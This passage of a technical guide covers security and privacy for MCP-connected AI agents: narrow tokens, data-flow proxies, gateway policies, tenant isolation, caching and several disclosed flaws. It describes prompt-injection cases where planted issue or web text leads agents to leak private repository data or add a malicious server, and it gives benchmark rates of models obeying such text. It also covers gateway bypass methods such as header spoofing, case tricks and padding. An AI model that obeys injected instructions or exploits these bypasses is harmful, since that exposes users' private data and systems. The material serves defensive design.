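The conditions can come from different servers. One server might read support tickets, a second might search the company's files, and a third might send email. A security team that approves each one separately can still create the dangerous combination by connecting all three to one agent.

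Private data can also leak without an attacker. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares an executive summary. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. Each call is permitted, but together they break the company's rule that salaries stay internal. The paper calls this permission laundering and cites a study that found 365 vulnerabilities involving several tools in 19 of the 20 agent applications it examined.

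### Effective permission

Under least privilege, an agent's effective permission is the set of actions that remain when three limits apply together:

```text
effective permission = what the user may do
                     ∩ what the token permits
                     ∩ what the task needs
```

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, so an action must be in all three sets.

Suppose a developer owns 20 repositories, one public and 19 private, and can take five actions on each: reading files, reading issues, commenting, opening pull requests and deleting the repository. Counting each action on each repository separately, the developer has 100 permissions. A broad token that covers everything except deletion grants 80 of them. The request to look at the game's open issues needs two, reading that repository's issues and reading its files.

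The effective permission should therefore contain two actions. GitHub enforces only the first two limits, however, because nothing in a request tells it what the task is. With the broad token, the agent can use all 80 permissions. A narrower token brings the second limit closer to the third:

| | Broad token | Token for the game only | Read-only token for the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions the agent can use | 80 | 4 | 2 |
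| Permissions beyond the task | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| Private repositories it can read | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Ways to publish on the game's page | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If the agent's token covers only the game repository, an attacker's issue could still make the agent post a foolish comment or open an unwanted pull request. It could not make the agent disclose the salary unless the agent can read it through another server.

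### Narrow tokens and short tool lists

GitHub advises users of its MCP server to grant the minimum scopes and to use separate tokens for separate projects. Separate tokens matter more here because scopes usually name a kind of action, not the objects it applies to. GitHub's classic `repo` scope covers every repository the user can reach, including private ones, so a token with only that scope would still have allowed the leak. Step-up authorization, which lets a client ask for more scopes when it needs them, has the same limitation if the scopes don't distinguish between repositories. Users can limit GitHub's fine-grained tokens to individual repositories.

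An operator can also reduce the number of tools by naming the exact ones needed in the `X-MCP-Tools` header (GitHub, 2025). An operator who needs only one tool for reading files and one for reading pull requests would otherwise load two groups containing 27 tools in total. Loading fewer tools also saves money, because tool descriptions take up space in the model's context. Loading three to ten of the most-used tools reduces that space by roughly 60 to 90 percent compared with the default groups. Since January 2026, the server has also automatically filtered its tool list according to the token's permissions (GitHub, 2026).

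The server's read-only mode removes every tool that changes something. With it on, the agent in the demonstration could still have read the private repositories but could not have opened the pull request. This mode only prevents leaks through GitHub. If the same agent can send email or fetch web pages, it can still leak the data, since even a request for a web page can carry data in its URL.

The client sets the tool list and read-only mode through headers in its own configuration. These settings restrict a misled model, which can't edit the configuration unless it has access to the file, but a thief who has copied the token can leave the headers out. Limits in the token itself apply to both the model and the thief.

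### Keeping strangers' text away from the agent

Invariant Labs argued in May 2025 that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by patching its server. GitHub has since added several server-side controls that make such an attack harder, though each covers only part of it.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began checking tool calls that involve public repositories for credentials such as access tokens. This would not have stopped the demonstration, because a salary does not look like a credential. In December, GitHub's server began removing invisible characters, hidden HTML and concealed text from issues and pull requests before the model receives them. This would not have helped either, because the attacker's issue was in ordinary visible English.

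Lockdown mode, also introduced in December, would have stopped it. In public repositories, the mode withholds text written by people without push access (the right to change the code). The server returns an error when asked for an outsider's issue and omits outsiders' comments from the lists it returns. The security company Aikido records that faulty checks in server versions before 1.0.3 could misidentify who had push access, so an outsider's text could still get through.

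Lockdown mode also makes the agent less useful. GitHub names issue triage, the sorting of incoming reports, as a workflow an attacker might hijack. But outsiders file most of the reports on a popular public project, and the agent can't sort reports it isn't allowed to read. Lockdown suits an agent that writes code for a known team better than one that responds to the public.

### Separate sessions and data-flow rules

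Invariant Labs recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. The rule compares each call with the earlier ones and stops the agent when the repository changes. In the demonstration, it would have let the agent read the game's issues but stopped it at the first private repository. The developer could still work on private code in a new session. This separation works only if nothing passes from one session to the next, so the host must not carry over a memory or summary that contains the attacker's text.

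A data-flow rule is more flexible because it lets the agent read from several places, while tracking where the data came from and restricting where it can go. Microsoft applies this method to the GitHub case by labelling the public issue "untrusted" and the repository content "private". Once the agent's context has both labels, a policy prevents the leak. In GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, an agent must hold a repository's tag before it can read its data. GitHub's MCP server includes code for attaching such labels to its results, but a separate service has to enforce them, according to the package's documentation on pkg.go.dev.

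ChainCaps puts the method into a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. Every piece of data has a budget, the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool combines several inputs, the output gets only the destinations that all of the inputs share and that the tool itself allows:

```text
budget(output) = limit(tool) ∩ budget(input 1) ∩ ... ∩ budget(input n)
```

In the GitHub example, the private file might have the budget {show to user, write to private repository}. The public issue might have {show to user, write to private repository, write to public repository}. Text that draws on both may go only to the user or a private repository. The pull request needs permission to write to a public repository, so the proxy blocks it. The calculation doesn't depend on who asked for the pull request or how persuasive the issue was. If the user wants to publish the text, the proxy requires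 a signed, single-use approval for that data and destination.

Jiang and colleagues tested the proxy on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones with five models, running each task three times with the proxy and three times without it:

| Model | Attack success without proxy | Attack success with proxy | Harmless tasks completed with proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
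| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Without the proxy, every model completed all the harmless tasks. The attacks that succeeded despite the proxy mostly passed data through shell commands or through scripts written to run later. The proxy can't monitor either route, so blocking them requires operating-system limits.

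These results depend on accurate manifests, the files the proxy uses to determine what each tool reads and where it can send data. In a separate comparison, expert manifests blocked every attack and manifests written with a checklist blocked 90.9 percent. Naive manifests blocked only 27.3 percent, and with them, agents completed only half of the harmless tasks.

The proxy can't determine which part of the model's context influenced a particular output, so it treats everything the model has read as a possible source. On a set of difficult harmless tasks, this caused false alarms in 45 percent of cases. Starting a new session for each task reduced the figure to 20 percent.

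Another design, CaMeL, limits the agent earlier by working out the sequence of steps from the user's request alone, so text that the agent retrieves later cannot change it (Liu, 2026, *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*). With CaMeL, the demonstration's request to look at the game's issues would have produced no step that reads private repositories.

### Human approval

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the user in the demonstration could have refused the pull request. Invariant Labs says that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that careful checking would avoid the leak, but that the researchers suspected many users didn't check. Neither source gives a figure for how many users skip the check. A user who confirms fifty harmless calls in a day has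 little reason to read the next one closely.

Liu's benchmark gives an idea of what approval achieves under fixed habits. It contains 18 attacks and 25 legitimate tasks. A script issues every request, so the results measure the controls and not the model's judgement:

| Controls | Attacks that succeeded (of 18) | Legitimate tasks completed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| None at execution | 18 | 25 |
| Connection checks, with an operator who approves every prompt | 11 | 24 |
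| Same checks, with an operator who declines high-risk prompts | 3 | 14 |
| A matching grant for every call | 0 | 25 |

The operator in the second row approves everything, so the connection checks must have stopped the seven attacks that failed. Declining every high-risk prompt stops most attacks but also blocks much of the work. An attentive person would presumably do better than either, but the benchmark doesn't include one. Liu wrote the attacks around the rules under test, which makes the perfect score in the last row less impressive.

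Liu treats approval as an extra condition that cannot replace a missing permission. If the agent's grant covers only the game's repository, a careless click on "allow" does not give it access to the private repositories. Each approval applies to one exact request, can be used only once and expires, and the runtime checks the permission again before acting.

This suggests asking users for approval only when an action crosses a boundary. Most users would see separate requests to read issues, read files and open a pull request as routine, but they would be much less likely to reflexively approve one request to publish text from a private repository on a public page.

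### Per-call policy at a gateway

A token usually carries the same permissions for as long as it lasts, while a per-call policy decides on each request separately. Liu's version allows a call only if an active grant matches the caller, tool, scopes and resource. The enforcing program must determine for itself which resource the call will reach. When Liu changed one version to trust the caller's statement of the resource, an unauthorized read succeeded. When Liu removed grant matching altogether, six more of the 18 attacks succeeded.

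An organisation can enforce such a policy in each MCP server or at a gateway in front of the servers. Liu built a central runtime and an independent gateway with the same rules, and the two gave identical decisions throughout the benchmark. A gateway is often easier to add, since it can cover servers that the organisation didn't write.

The July 2026 revision of MCP makes a simple gateway policy easier to enforce because the gateway can read the tool's name from the `Mcp-Name` header. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, published by the authorization vendor Permit, gives the example of a gateway that treats `read_ticket` as low-risk but requires human approval for `issue_refund`.

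Checking the tool's name alone would not have stopped the GitHub leak. A call to read a file has the same `Mcp-Name` whether the file is in the public game repository or a private one, because the repository is an argument in the body. A server can mark an argument so that clients copy it into a header. But SEP-2243, the Model Context Protocol's proposal for these headers, warns that proxies and logging systems can then read the value, and that the server must still check it against the user's permissions.

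### When the header and the body disagree

Suppose a gateway permits `issue_read` but refuses `issue_write`, and a caller puts `issue_read` in the header and `issue_write` in the body. If the gateway reads only the header, it approves the request, and if the server doesn't compare the header with the body, it runs `issue_write`. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warned of this bypass in *The New MCP Specification* before the revision took effect.

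An injected instruction would not normally cause it by itself, because the client copies the header from the body and the model never writes the header directly. The danger comes from someone who can write the whole request, such as a thief with a stolen token or the developer of a malicious client.

The server's mandatory comparison of header and body stops such a caller. If the names differ, the server returns status 400 and this kind of error:

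```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 21,
  "error": {
    "code": -32020,
    "message": "Header mismatch: Mcp-Name is 'issue_read', body has 'issue_write'"
  }
}
```

The check must run on the server that executes the call. In Liu's benchmark, removing it allowed two more attacks. Servers on older revisions don't have to make the comparison, so the Model Context Protocol recommends that a gateway with header-based rules reject requests whose protocol version is missing or too old. The Agentic AI Foundation gives a sample rule that accepts only version 2026-07-28.

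Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* recommends that gateways refuse calls based on the header alone but read the body before allowing a sensitive call. Refusing a call whose header names a forbidden tool is safe because if the body names the same tool, the refusal is correct, and if it doesn't, the server would have rejected the request anyway. Allowing a call based on the header alone relies on the server to check that the header and body match.

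Flaws in two gateways show the difficulties of reading the body. Envoy AI Gateway ignored case when it read field names, although the message format is case-sensitive. According to GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026), a request could therefore name a permitted tool in the proper field and a different tool in a field whose name differed only in capitalisation. An earlier checkpoint would approve the permitted tool, and Envoy would then rewrite the request to call the other. The maintainers fixed this in version 0.6.0. GitLab rates the severity as low, but an organisation that relies on the earlier checkpoint for its tool permissions might rate it higher.

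The other gateway, agentgateway, checked only the first part of a long request but forwarded all of it. In *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, Guan (2026) got a forbidden value past a rule by placing it after a large block of padding. Since version 1.4.0, a rule that needs the whole request body fails to evaluate if the body is too long. But a "deny" rule that fails to evaluate does not reject the request, so the documentation recommends "allow" or "require" rules, which let a request through only if they evaluate successfully.

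Guan also found that agentgateway could combine one route's policy with another route's connection. A client opened a session on a route that was supposed to refuse all traffic, then reused the session's identifier on a permissive route. The gateway applied the permissive route's policy but sent the calls to the sensitive server behind the first route. The July revision of MCP has no such sessions, but a gateway that still serves older clients needs the fix, which is also in version 1.4.0.

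### How much usefulness the limits cost

The main objection to least privilege is that it makes agents less useful. Invariant Labs itself wrote that token permissions often impose rigid limits on what an agent can do, and it sells a product that applies rules at runtime instead. In the demonstration, a token limited to the game's repository would not have hindered the user, because the task didn't involve any other repository. Narrow permissions become a problem when work spans several repositories or when nobody can predict which actions a task will need.

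Liu measured how much the controls reduced task completion, using live models on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated email, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The agents could use every reading tool, but could make only the changes that appear in the benchmark's own solution to each task. This nearly enforces the third limit in the formula, what the task needs. On 24 tasks without attacks, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 19 with no controls, 16 with the gateway and 17 with the runtime. In a follow-up with three other models, agents completed 68 of 69 runs without controls, 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with the runtime, a loss of about one task in ten with either control.

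Of 241 refused changes that Liu examined afterwards, 219 differed in substance from the benchmark's solution, for example in the date or title of an event, and only one was equivalent to it. Relaxing the rules on formatting would not have permitted any of them. Some of these changes may still have been reasonable ways to do the job, since a different title is not necessarily wrong. Real organisations have no model solution from which to derive permissions, so they would have to write broader grants, which would refuse less legitimate work but leave more room for an attacker.

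The benefit depended heavily on the model. Without controls, DeepSeek V4 Pro carried out four of the attackers' goals, including a money transfer and a phishing message. With the controls in place, it made ten such calls, and the controls blocked all of them. GPT-6.1 Sol received the attackers' text in 141 of 144 sessions and never tried to follow it. The three models in the follow-up made no attempt in 209 conclusive runs, even after another model had rewritten the attack once. For those models, the limits reduced the number of completed tasks and prevented no attack in the test. That is a fair argument against very strict grants for low-risk work, but a weaker one where a single leak would be serious, because the follow-up results are consistent with a success rate of up to 1.8 percent and an attacker can file unlimited issues on GitHub.

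Another of Liu's experiments compared kinds of limits using real MCP servers and prescribed sequences of calls. Per-call grants specify which tools and destinations the agent may use. A session budget, modelled on ChainCaps, restricts all sending after the agent has read a secret. With sealed references, the agent receives an identifier instead of the secret text and can pass that identifier only to destinations that accept that kind of data.

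| Sequence | Per-call grants | Session budget | Sealed references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a file outside the grant | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read a secret, send it to a permitted web address | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read a secret, send an unrelated note | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Send a secret the agent already knows | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Copy a secret that has no label or the wrong one | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

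The second row is essentially the GitHub leak. If the agent's grants cover both the private repository and the public game, checking each call separately does not stop the leak, because every call is permitted. The session budget stops it but also refuses harmless work. This result is less favourable than the 96 to 100 percent completion that Jiang and colleagues report, though it fits their higher rate of false alarms on difficult tasks. Sealed references avoid both problems in this test, but the model can't read what it is handling, so the agent could move a private file but not summarise it. Liu's version refused even a legitimate request to show the text to the user.

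None of these methods adds a serious delay. On a real MCP server, Liu's gateway added at most 0.1 milliseconds to copying a file, the runtime added about 0.3, and ChainCaps added more than 7, far above the 0.13 per call that its developers report. A user would not notice even the longest of these delays, since GPT-6.1 Sol took a median of 4.6 seconds per model request.

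## Data privacy: the Asana leak between customers

In the GitHub demonstration, data leaked out of one user's account. A server shared by several companies must also keep each company's data from the others, and it can fail to do so even without an attacker. In June 2025 Asana, which makes project management software, found that its MCP server might have shown customers' data to users at other companies.

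### What Asana disclosed

Asana released the server on 1 May 2025 and discovered the bug on 4 June. UpGuard (2025), a security company that published parts of Asana's notice to customers, reports that the bug appears to date from the release, so the exposure lasted about five weeks. Asana said in the notice that the bug could have exposed "certain information from your Asana domain [one organisation's account] to other Asana MCP users".

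Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) lists task details, project metadata, team information, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk, and gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers. According to UpGuard, Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the server. The estimate may therefore include all customers at risk rather than only those with confirmed leaks.

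Asana took the server offline when it found the bug. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the company's status updates, shows that Asana described the outage as maintenance on 5 June and first mentioned a bug in the updates on 16 June, the day it notified customers. The server returned on 17 June, and customers had to reconnect manually. They could ask Asana for logs of their users' activity, and Asana asked them to delete any data that belonged to someone else.

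Asana has not publicly explained the cause. Lyons reports in The Register that the incident report gives no details of the coding error. Asana said the exposure did not result from a hack, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another company's data. Asana promised a full post-mortem, but only to customers who requested it.

Several faults would fit the public facts. A database query might not have filtered by customer, a cache might have returned one company's result to another, or the server might have mixed up the stored state of two users. Asana says it fixed the code promptly, so the twelve-day outage does not prove that it had to redesign how it separated customers' data.

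### Checking the tenant on every read

Whatever the fault was, a shared server needs to check each read against the tenant and the user in the verified token. For a tool that opens a task, the database query could look like this:

```sql
SELECT title, notes
FROM tasks
WHERE id = :task_id           -- from the tool's arguments
  AND tenant_id = :tenant     -- from the verified token
  AND id IN (SELECT task_id FROM task_access
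             WHERE tenant_id = :tenant
               AND user_id = :user)   -- from the verified token
```

The model can supply any task number, but the query returns nothing if the task belongs to another company. The last condition ensures that the query also returns nothing for a colleague's private task within the same company.

A developer who has to write these conditions into forty tools may forget one. Many databases have a feature called row-level security that can add the tenant condition to every query automatically, so a tool that omits it doesn't expose every customer's data.

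A server must not determine the tenant from anything the caller can write. Zavodchik and colleagues give the example of a client that puts `"tenant": "admin"` in a request's `_meta` object. That object is unsigned, so a server that trusts it could give the client access to another tenant's data.

HTTP headers carry the same risk. In one example from the Model Context Protocol's SEP-2243, a service copies a tenant ID from the tool's arguments into a header to route the request. A caller can write the same false tenant ID in both the header and the body, so the server must check the ID against the user's permissions as well as compare the two.

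### When user B presents user A's handle

The July 2026 revision of MCP made this duty more visible by replacing sessions with state handles that the model carries from call to call. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) explains that sessions never had a consistent meaning. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop clients kept one open until the user quit the program. Server developers could not tell whether a session represented one conversation or many.

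Suppose Ana at Brightwell and Ben at Corvane use the same hosted expense service. Ana's agent starts a claim, and the server returns the handle `clm_9f4c27e0b1d84a6c93e5a7d2f0486b1e`. Ana pastes part of the conversation into a public support forum, where Ben finds the handle. Ben then calls `get_claim` with it, using a valid token of his own:

| Step | Server uses the handle alone | Server binds the handle to its owner |
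|---|---|---|
| Verify Ben's token | Pass | Pass |
| Build the lookup key | `clm_9f4c...` | `corvane:ben:clm_9f4c...` |
| Find the record | Ana's claim | No record |
| Reply to Ben | Ana's receipts and bank details | "Claim not found" |

Authentication succeeds in both columns because Ben is a real customer. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends storing state under a key that combines the handle with the user ID from the verified token. A service with many tenants should also include the tenant in the key, as in the example, because two companies may each have an employee called `ben`.

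Binding also stops the reverse attack, in which Ben plants his own handle in text that Ana's agent reads, hoping the agent will add Ana's receipts to his claim. The server looks up Ben's handle under Ana's name and finds nothing.

Strict binding makes sharing harder. Alexander lists as an advantage of handles that a user can pass one to a colleague or another agent. To support this, the server needs an access list for each record, much as an online document has an address that anyone may see and a list of people who may open it. But Ben could then share a claim with Ana and plant its handle, so the server should let recipients decide whether to accept a shared record.

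A server without authentication has no user to bind a handle to, so anyone who has the handle can use it. Alexander recommends that such handles contain at least 128 random bits and expire. The random bits make a handle impractical to guess, but a copied handle works until it expires.

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that prompt injection can now let an attacker obtain a valid handle without touching the server. This is a minor problem if the server checks that the caller owns the handle, but a serious one otherwise. Kale also recommends validating the handle on every request. Alexander calls the change an increase in exposure rather than a new kind of vulnerability. Sessions had the same flaw in at least one widely used implementation, MCP's Python development kit, which found a session by its identifier alone without checking that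 the caller had created it.

A server may also hand state to the client when it pauses a call to ask the user something. It packs its progress into a field called `requestState`, which the client returns with the answer. Zavodchik and colleagues point out that MCP developers are supposed to verify the integrity of this state, but the protocol defines no standard method. A digital signature would reveal any alteration, but Ben could still return Ana's unaltered state, so the signed content should also name the user and tenant.

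### Cached results

A correct access check on the server doesn't protect data if a cache answers the request instead. The July revision requires servers to label certain results with `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds a client may treat them as fresh, and `cacheScope`, which is either `public` or `private`. The labels apply to lists of tools, prompts and resources, the server's description of itself, and the contents of resources (documents or records that a client reads by address). Tool call results don't have these labels.

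Suppose the expense service offers a spending report at one address for all its customers and fills it in according to the token. A developer marks the result as public by mistake:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "contents": [{
    "uri": "report://monthly-spend",
    "text": "Brightwell, November: EUR 212,400"
  }],
  "ttlMs": 600000,
  "cacheScope": "public"
}
```

Ana requests the report through a gateway, which stores the result. Two minutes later, Ben requests the same address with the same method and parameters. The stored copy is still fresh, so the gateway sends him Brightwell's figures. The server's tenant check never runs because Ben's request never reaches the server.

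If `cacheScope` is `private`, the gateway may reuse the result only for the same authorization context. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) says a different access token requires a different cache. It also forbids servers from relying on `cacheScope` alone for access control, because the field is only an instruction to caches and a faulty cache can fail to follow it.

The official Python kit reduces the chance of this mistake. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, it marks every result as private and immediately stale unless the developer changes the settings. A developer who wants a faster service has to decide which results are identical for every user. These usually include a fixed tool list, but not one that varies with the user's permissions.

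Even a private cache can keep a result after the user loses permission to see it. If Ana's client stores the report at 09:59 with a lifetime of ten minutes and she loses access at 10:00, the client may keep showing it until 10:09. Sensitive results need a short cache lifetime or no caching at all.

Before launch, an operator can test for all these faults with two dummy companies. The operator collects every record number, resource address and handle that company A receives, then requests each one with company B's token. These requests should go through the production gateway just after company A has made the same ones, so that the caches hold company A's responses.

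### Secrets in the conversation and in headers

Like handles, API keys (passwords for programs) can end up in conversations. If a server requires a key as a tool argument, the user types it into the chat. The model provider then receives the key, the host may save it in the chat history, and the model can pass it to another server.

MCP has a separate procedure for such requests, called elicitation, which has two modes. In form mode, the client shows the user a form and sends the answers to the server. In URL mode, the client sends the user to a web page. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) forbids servers from using form mode for passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials.

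To collect an API key in URL mode, the server returns the address of its own web page. The client must show the user the domain and ask for consent before opening the page, and it must not load the page in advance. The user types the key into the page, and the server stores it under that user's identity. The client sends the server only confirmation that the user agreed to open the page, so the key never passes through the client or the model.

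The server must still check who opens the page. Otherwise, Ben could start the request and send the link to Ana. If Ana then connected her bank account, the server would store that connection under Ben's name. The page should require a login and refuse anyone except the user who started the request. The page's address must not contain personal data or grant access to anything without a login.

MCP's ban on requesting sensitive information through forms covers only secrets and credentials that grant access or authorize transactions. Servers may still use forms to ask for names and email addresses, provided that the user can review and decline the request. A form that asks for a medical diagnosis doesn't break the rule either, although data protection law treats health data as especially sensitive. The organisation therefore has to set its own rules on which servers may ask for personal data.

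Tool arguments can also leak on the way to the server if its developer has marked them for copying into HTTP headers. If the `email` argument of a staff directory carries the mark, `x-mcp-header`, each search produces a header like this:

```http
Mcp-Param-Email: ana@brightwell.example
```

Load balancers and proxies that handle the unencrypted request may then write the address to their logs. SEP-2243 says that developers should not mark passwords, keys, tokens or personal data in this way. The client encodes some values in Base64, which anyone can decode without a key. An organisation that connects to somebody else's server can find the marked arguments in the tool list, and should reject any tool that marks a sensitive one.

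### What each party receives

A request can disclose personal data even when every control works, because several parties need some of the data to do their jobs. Suppose the employee from the earlier example asks the assistant to find the duplicate charge from Harlow Paper and have the supplier's agent correct it. With an outside model provider and a hosted invoice server, the data might spread as follows:

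| Recipient | What it receives | What it could do without |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The conversation, tool descriptions and tool results | Bank details and staff names in the invoice records |
| Invoice server | The tool's arguments and the access token | The employee's reason for asking |
| Gateway operator | Headers, and the body if the gateway decrypts it | Personal data in headers |
| Supplier's agent | The message and any attached files | Internal remarks and other suppliers' prices |

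The model provider usually receives the most data, because every tool result the model reads is sent to it. The supplier's agent may receive very little, but the buyer has the least control over what happens to that data, because A2A hides the agent's inner workings.

Data minimisation means limiting personal data to what the purpose requires. This is easiest to do in the design of the tool. A tool that returns "2 invoices, total EUR 4,180" discloses much less than one that returns both complete records and leaves the model to add them up. Narrow arguments such as `supplier` and `month` also help because they leave little room for personal data, whereas a model can put much of the conversation into a free-text field called `context`.

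When data must pass through the model, the host can redact it first. If an invoice remark reads "Ana Reyes is on sick leave, send questions to Tom Hale", the host can replace the names with `PERSON_1` and `PERSON_2` and store the list of real names without sharing it. The model can still draft a message to `PERSON_2`, and the host restores the name before sending it. Redacting only the final answer would be too late because the model provider would already have the names.

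Redaction software finds card numbers and email addresses easily because they follow a pattern, but it may not recognise "our only driver in Leeds" as a description of one person. It can also remove a detail that the task needs. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, text with replaced names is still personal data for the organisation that holds the list linking the replacements to the real names.

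### Retention

One request can leave copies of data in the chat history, the model provider's systems, the server's stored state, a cache and the supplier's task records. Deleting the conversation removes only the copy in the chat history. Asana asked customers to delete other companies' data, but this was harder than it sounds because a user's AI application might have kept the data in old chats or sent it to a model provider.

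MCP does little to help with deletion. `ttlMs` sets how long a result counts as fresh but doesn't limit how long a client may keep it. A client may also serve an expired copy if it can't reach the server. MCP has no standard command for deleting the state behind a handle. Alexander suggests that servers offer a tool for this and state the expiry rule in the tool's description, but neither is mandatory. The rule might be, for example, that a basket expires after 24 idle hours.

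The GDPR allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose of processing requires. In practice, an organisation has to set a retention period for each copy, write the periods for outside parties into contracts, and test that deletion works. Audit records need their own retention period, which is usually longer.

### Controllers and processors

The GDPR assigns different duties to controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. An agent is software and can be neither, so the duties fall on the organisations involved.

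In the invoice example, the employer is the controller. The model provider and the operator of the hosted server are normally processors, and the employer needs a contract with each. A provider that uses the conversations for its own purposes, such as training a model, becomes a controller for that use. Someone who only writes the software for a local server and never receives the data is usually neither a controller nor a processor. The supplier is probably a separate controller, since it handles the complaint for its own business.

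These roles also determine who must report a leak. A processor must tell the controller about a personal data breach without undue delay, and the controller generally has 72 hours after learning of it to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Asana would normally be a processor for its customers' project data. It notified them twelve days after finding the bug, but public records don't show when it learned that the bug had put personal data at risk. It is therefore unclear whether Asana notified customers without undue delay where the GDPR applied.

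These rules are hard to apply to agents because agents can choose recipients while they work. Under the GDPR, a controller must have a contract with a processor before sending it any data, and a processor needs the controller's authorisation before it engages another processor. An agent may find a new server and send it a customer's complaint before anyone has checked either condition. The simplest remedy is to let the agent contact only servers and remote agents that the organisation has already approved.

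Data protection authorities have not fully settled how responsibility is divided between controllers and processors. Under 2021 guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, a processor may choose technical details such as the software. The controller decides which data to use, how long to keep it and who receives it. The guidelines predate agents of this kind, and an agent's vendor may influence those decisions by how it designs the agent.

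The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK GDPR, said in a January 2026 report that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the AI agents they develop or deploy. It also listed dividing controller and processor responsibilities along the supply chain as one of the difficulties, but gave no general formula for doing so. The report explores emerging technology and is not formal guidance. If a company's agent hands work to a supplier's agent, which then calls a third, the company still has to work out who is a controller and who is a processor from the facts of each transfer.

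## Isolation: servers that run commands and reach internal networks

Narrowly scoped tokens limit an agent's tool calls, but not what the MCP server's own process can do. An attacker who manages to run a command on the server's machine can open files directly, without making a tool call or needing a token scope. Isolation limits what the attacker can reach from there.

Some published flaws in MCP programs let strangers make a program run their commands. Others let strangers make a program send requests into its own internal network, which is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

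### MCP Inspector: commands from a web page

MCP Inspector is the official tool for testing MCP servers. The developer opens its control page in a browser. To start the server under test, the page sends a command to a small proxy on the same machine, and the proxy runs it.

Before version 0.14.1, the proxy accepted such commands from anyone. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) attributes this to missing authentication between the page and the proxy. Lumelsky (2025) demonstrated in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* that any website the developer visited could exploit the flaw. A script on the site sent a request to 0.0.0.0, an address that leads to the visitor's own machine and that major browsers failed to block. The proxy then ran the command in the request. Browsers normally prevent one site from reading another's replies, but the attack worked without reading the reply.

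The command ran with the developer's rights, so it could read source code and keys and connect to other machines on the company network. Following the official quickstart guide was enough to put a developer at risk, because its `mcp dev` command started Inspector by default. Lumelsky also found copies of Inspector reachable from the internet, which an attacker could exploit without a victim's browser.

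Anthropic's fix makes the proxy require a session token and check which website a request comes from. The proxy was meant to accept requests only from its own machine, but a browser on that machine can relay them from any site. The Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that local servers use the stdio transport, which only the client can reach, or else require a token or use a restricted local socket.

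### mcp-remote: commands in a login address

mcp-remote is a bridge that lets a host connect to remote MCP servers even if the host supports only local ones. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) traces its flaw to OAuth discovery. When a server asks for a login, mcp-remote fetches the metadata that lists the login page's address and opens that address in the user's browser.

Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 didn't check that the login address was a web address. On Windows, the library that opened the address inserted it into a command for PowerShell, the system's command interpreter, so a malicious server could hide commands in it. The attack worked on first contact, before the user had logged in or the model had chosen a tool, so requiring approval for tool calls could not have stopped it. The issuer check in MCP's current rules wouldn't have helped either, because an attacker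 can publish a correct issuer alongside a malicious login address.

On Windows, the attacker could run any command with the user's rights. On macOS and Linux, JFrog's researchers could start programs but had only limited control over their arguments. If the connection used unencrypted HTTP, someone on the same local network could also carry out the attack by altering a legitimate server's reply.

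Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw. MCP's security guidance now requires clients to reject any login address that doesn't begin with `https://`, except that local addresses may use `http://` during development. The guidance also forbids clients from using a command interpreter to open login addresses.

### Commands in stdio configuration

A host that uses a local server needs to know how to start it. The configuration usually looks like this:

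```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "invoices": {
      "command": "python",
      "args": ["invoice_server.py"]
    }
  }
}
```

The host passes `command` and `args` to the operating system, which starts the program before the client sends its first MCP message. If the program is not an MCP server, the client reports an error, but the program has already run. Anyone who can change these two fields can therefore run any program that the host's account can run.

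In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that many products let outsiders change them. The security company made more than 30 disclosures and ran commands on six live platforms. Three cases show different missing checks:

- **Letta**, a platform for building agents, offered its users only remote server types on its settings page. Its back end still accepted the stdio type. The researchers altered a request after it left the page, and Letta's production servers ran their command.
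- **Flowise**, another agent builder, permitted only certain programs and removed special characters. One of the permitted programs was `npx`, whose purpose is to download and run other programs, so the researchers used it to start a forbidden one.
- **Windsurf**, a code editor with a built-in agent, let the agent edit the MCP configuration file. An injected instruction on a website made the agent add a new server entry, and Windsurf ran its command without asking.

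OX calls the Windsurf attack "zero-click", but in its description the user first copies a prompt from the attacker's site. OX also demonstrated attacks on Langflow, a tool for building agent workflows, and attacks through public server registries.

What a command can reach depends on where it runs. In Windsurf, it ran on one developer's machine, while on a hosted platform such as Letta, it ran on a server that may hold many customers' data and keys.

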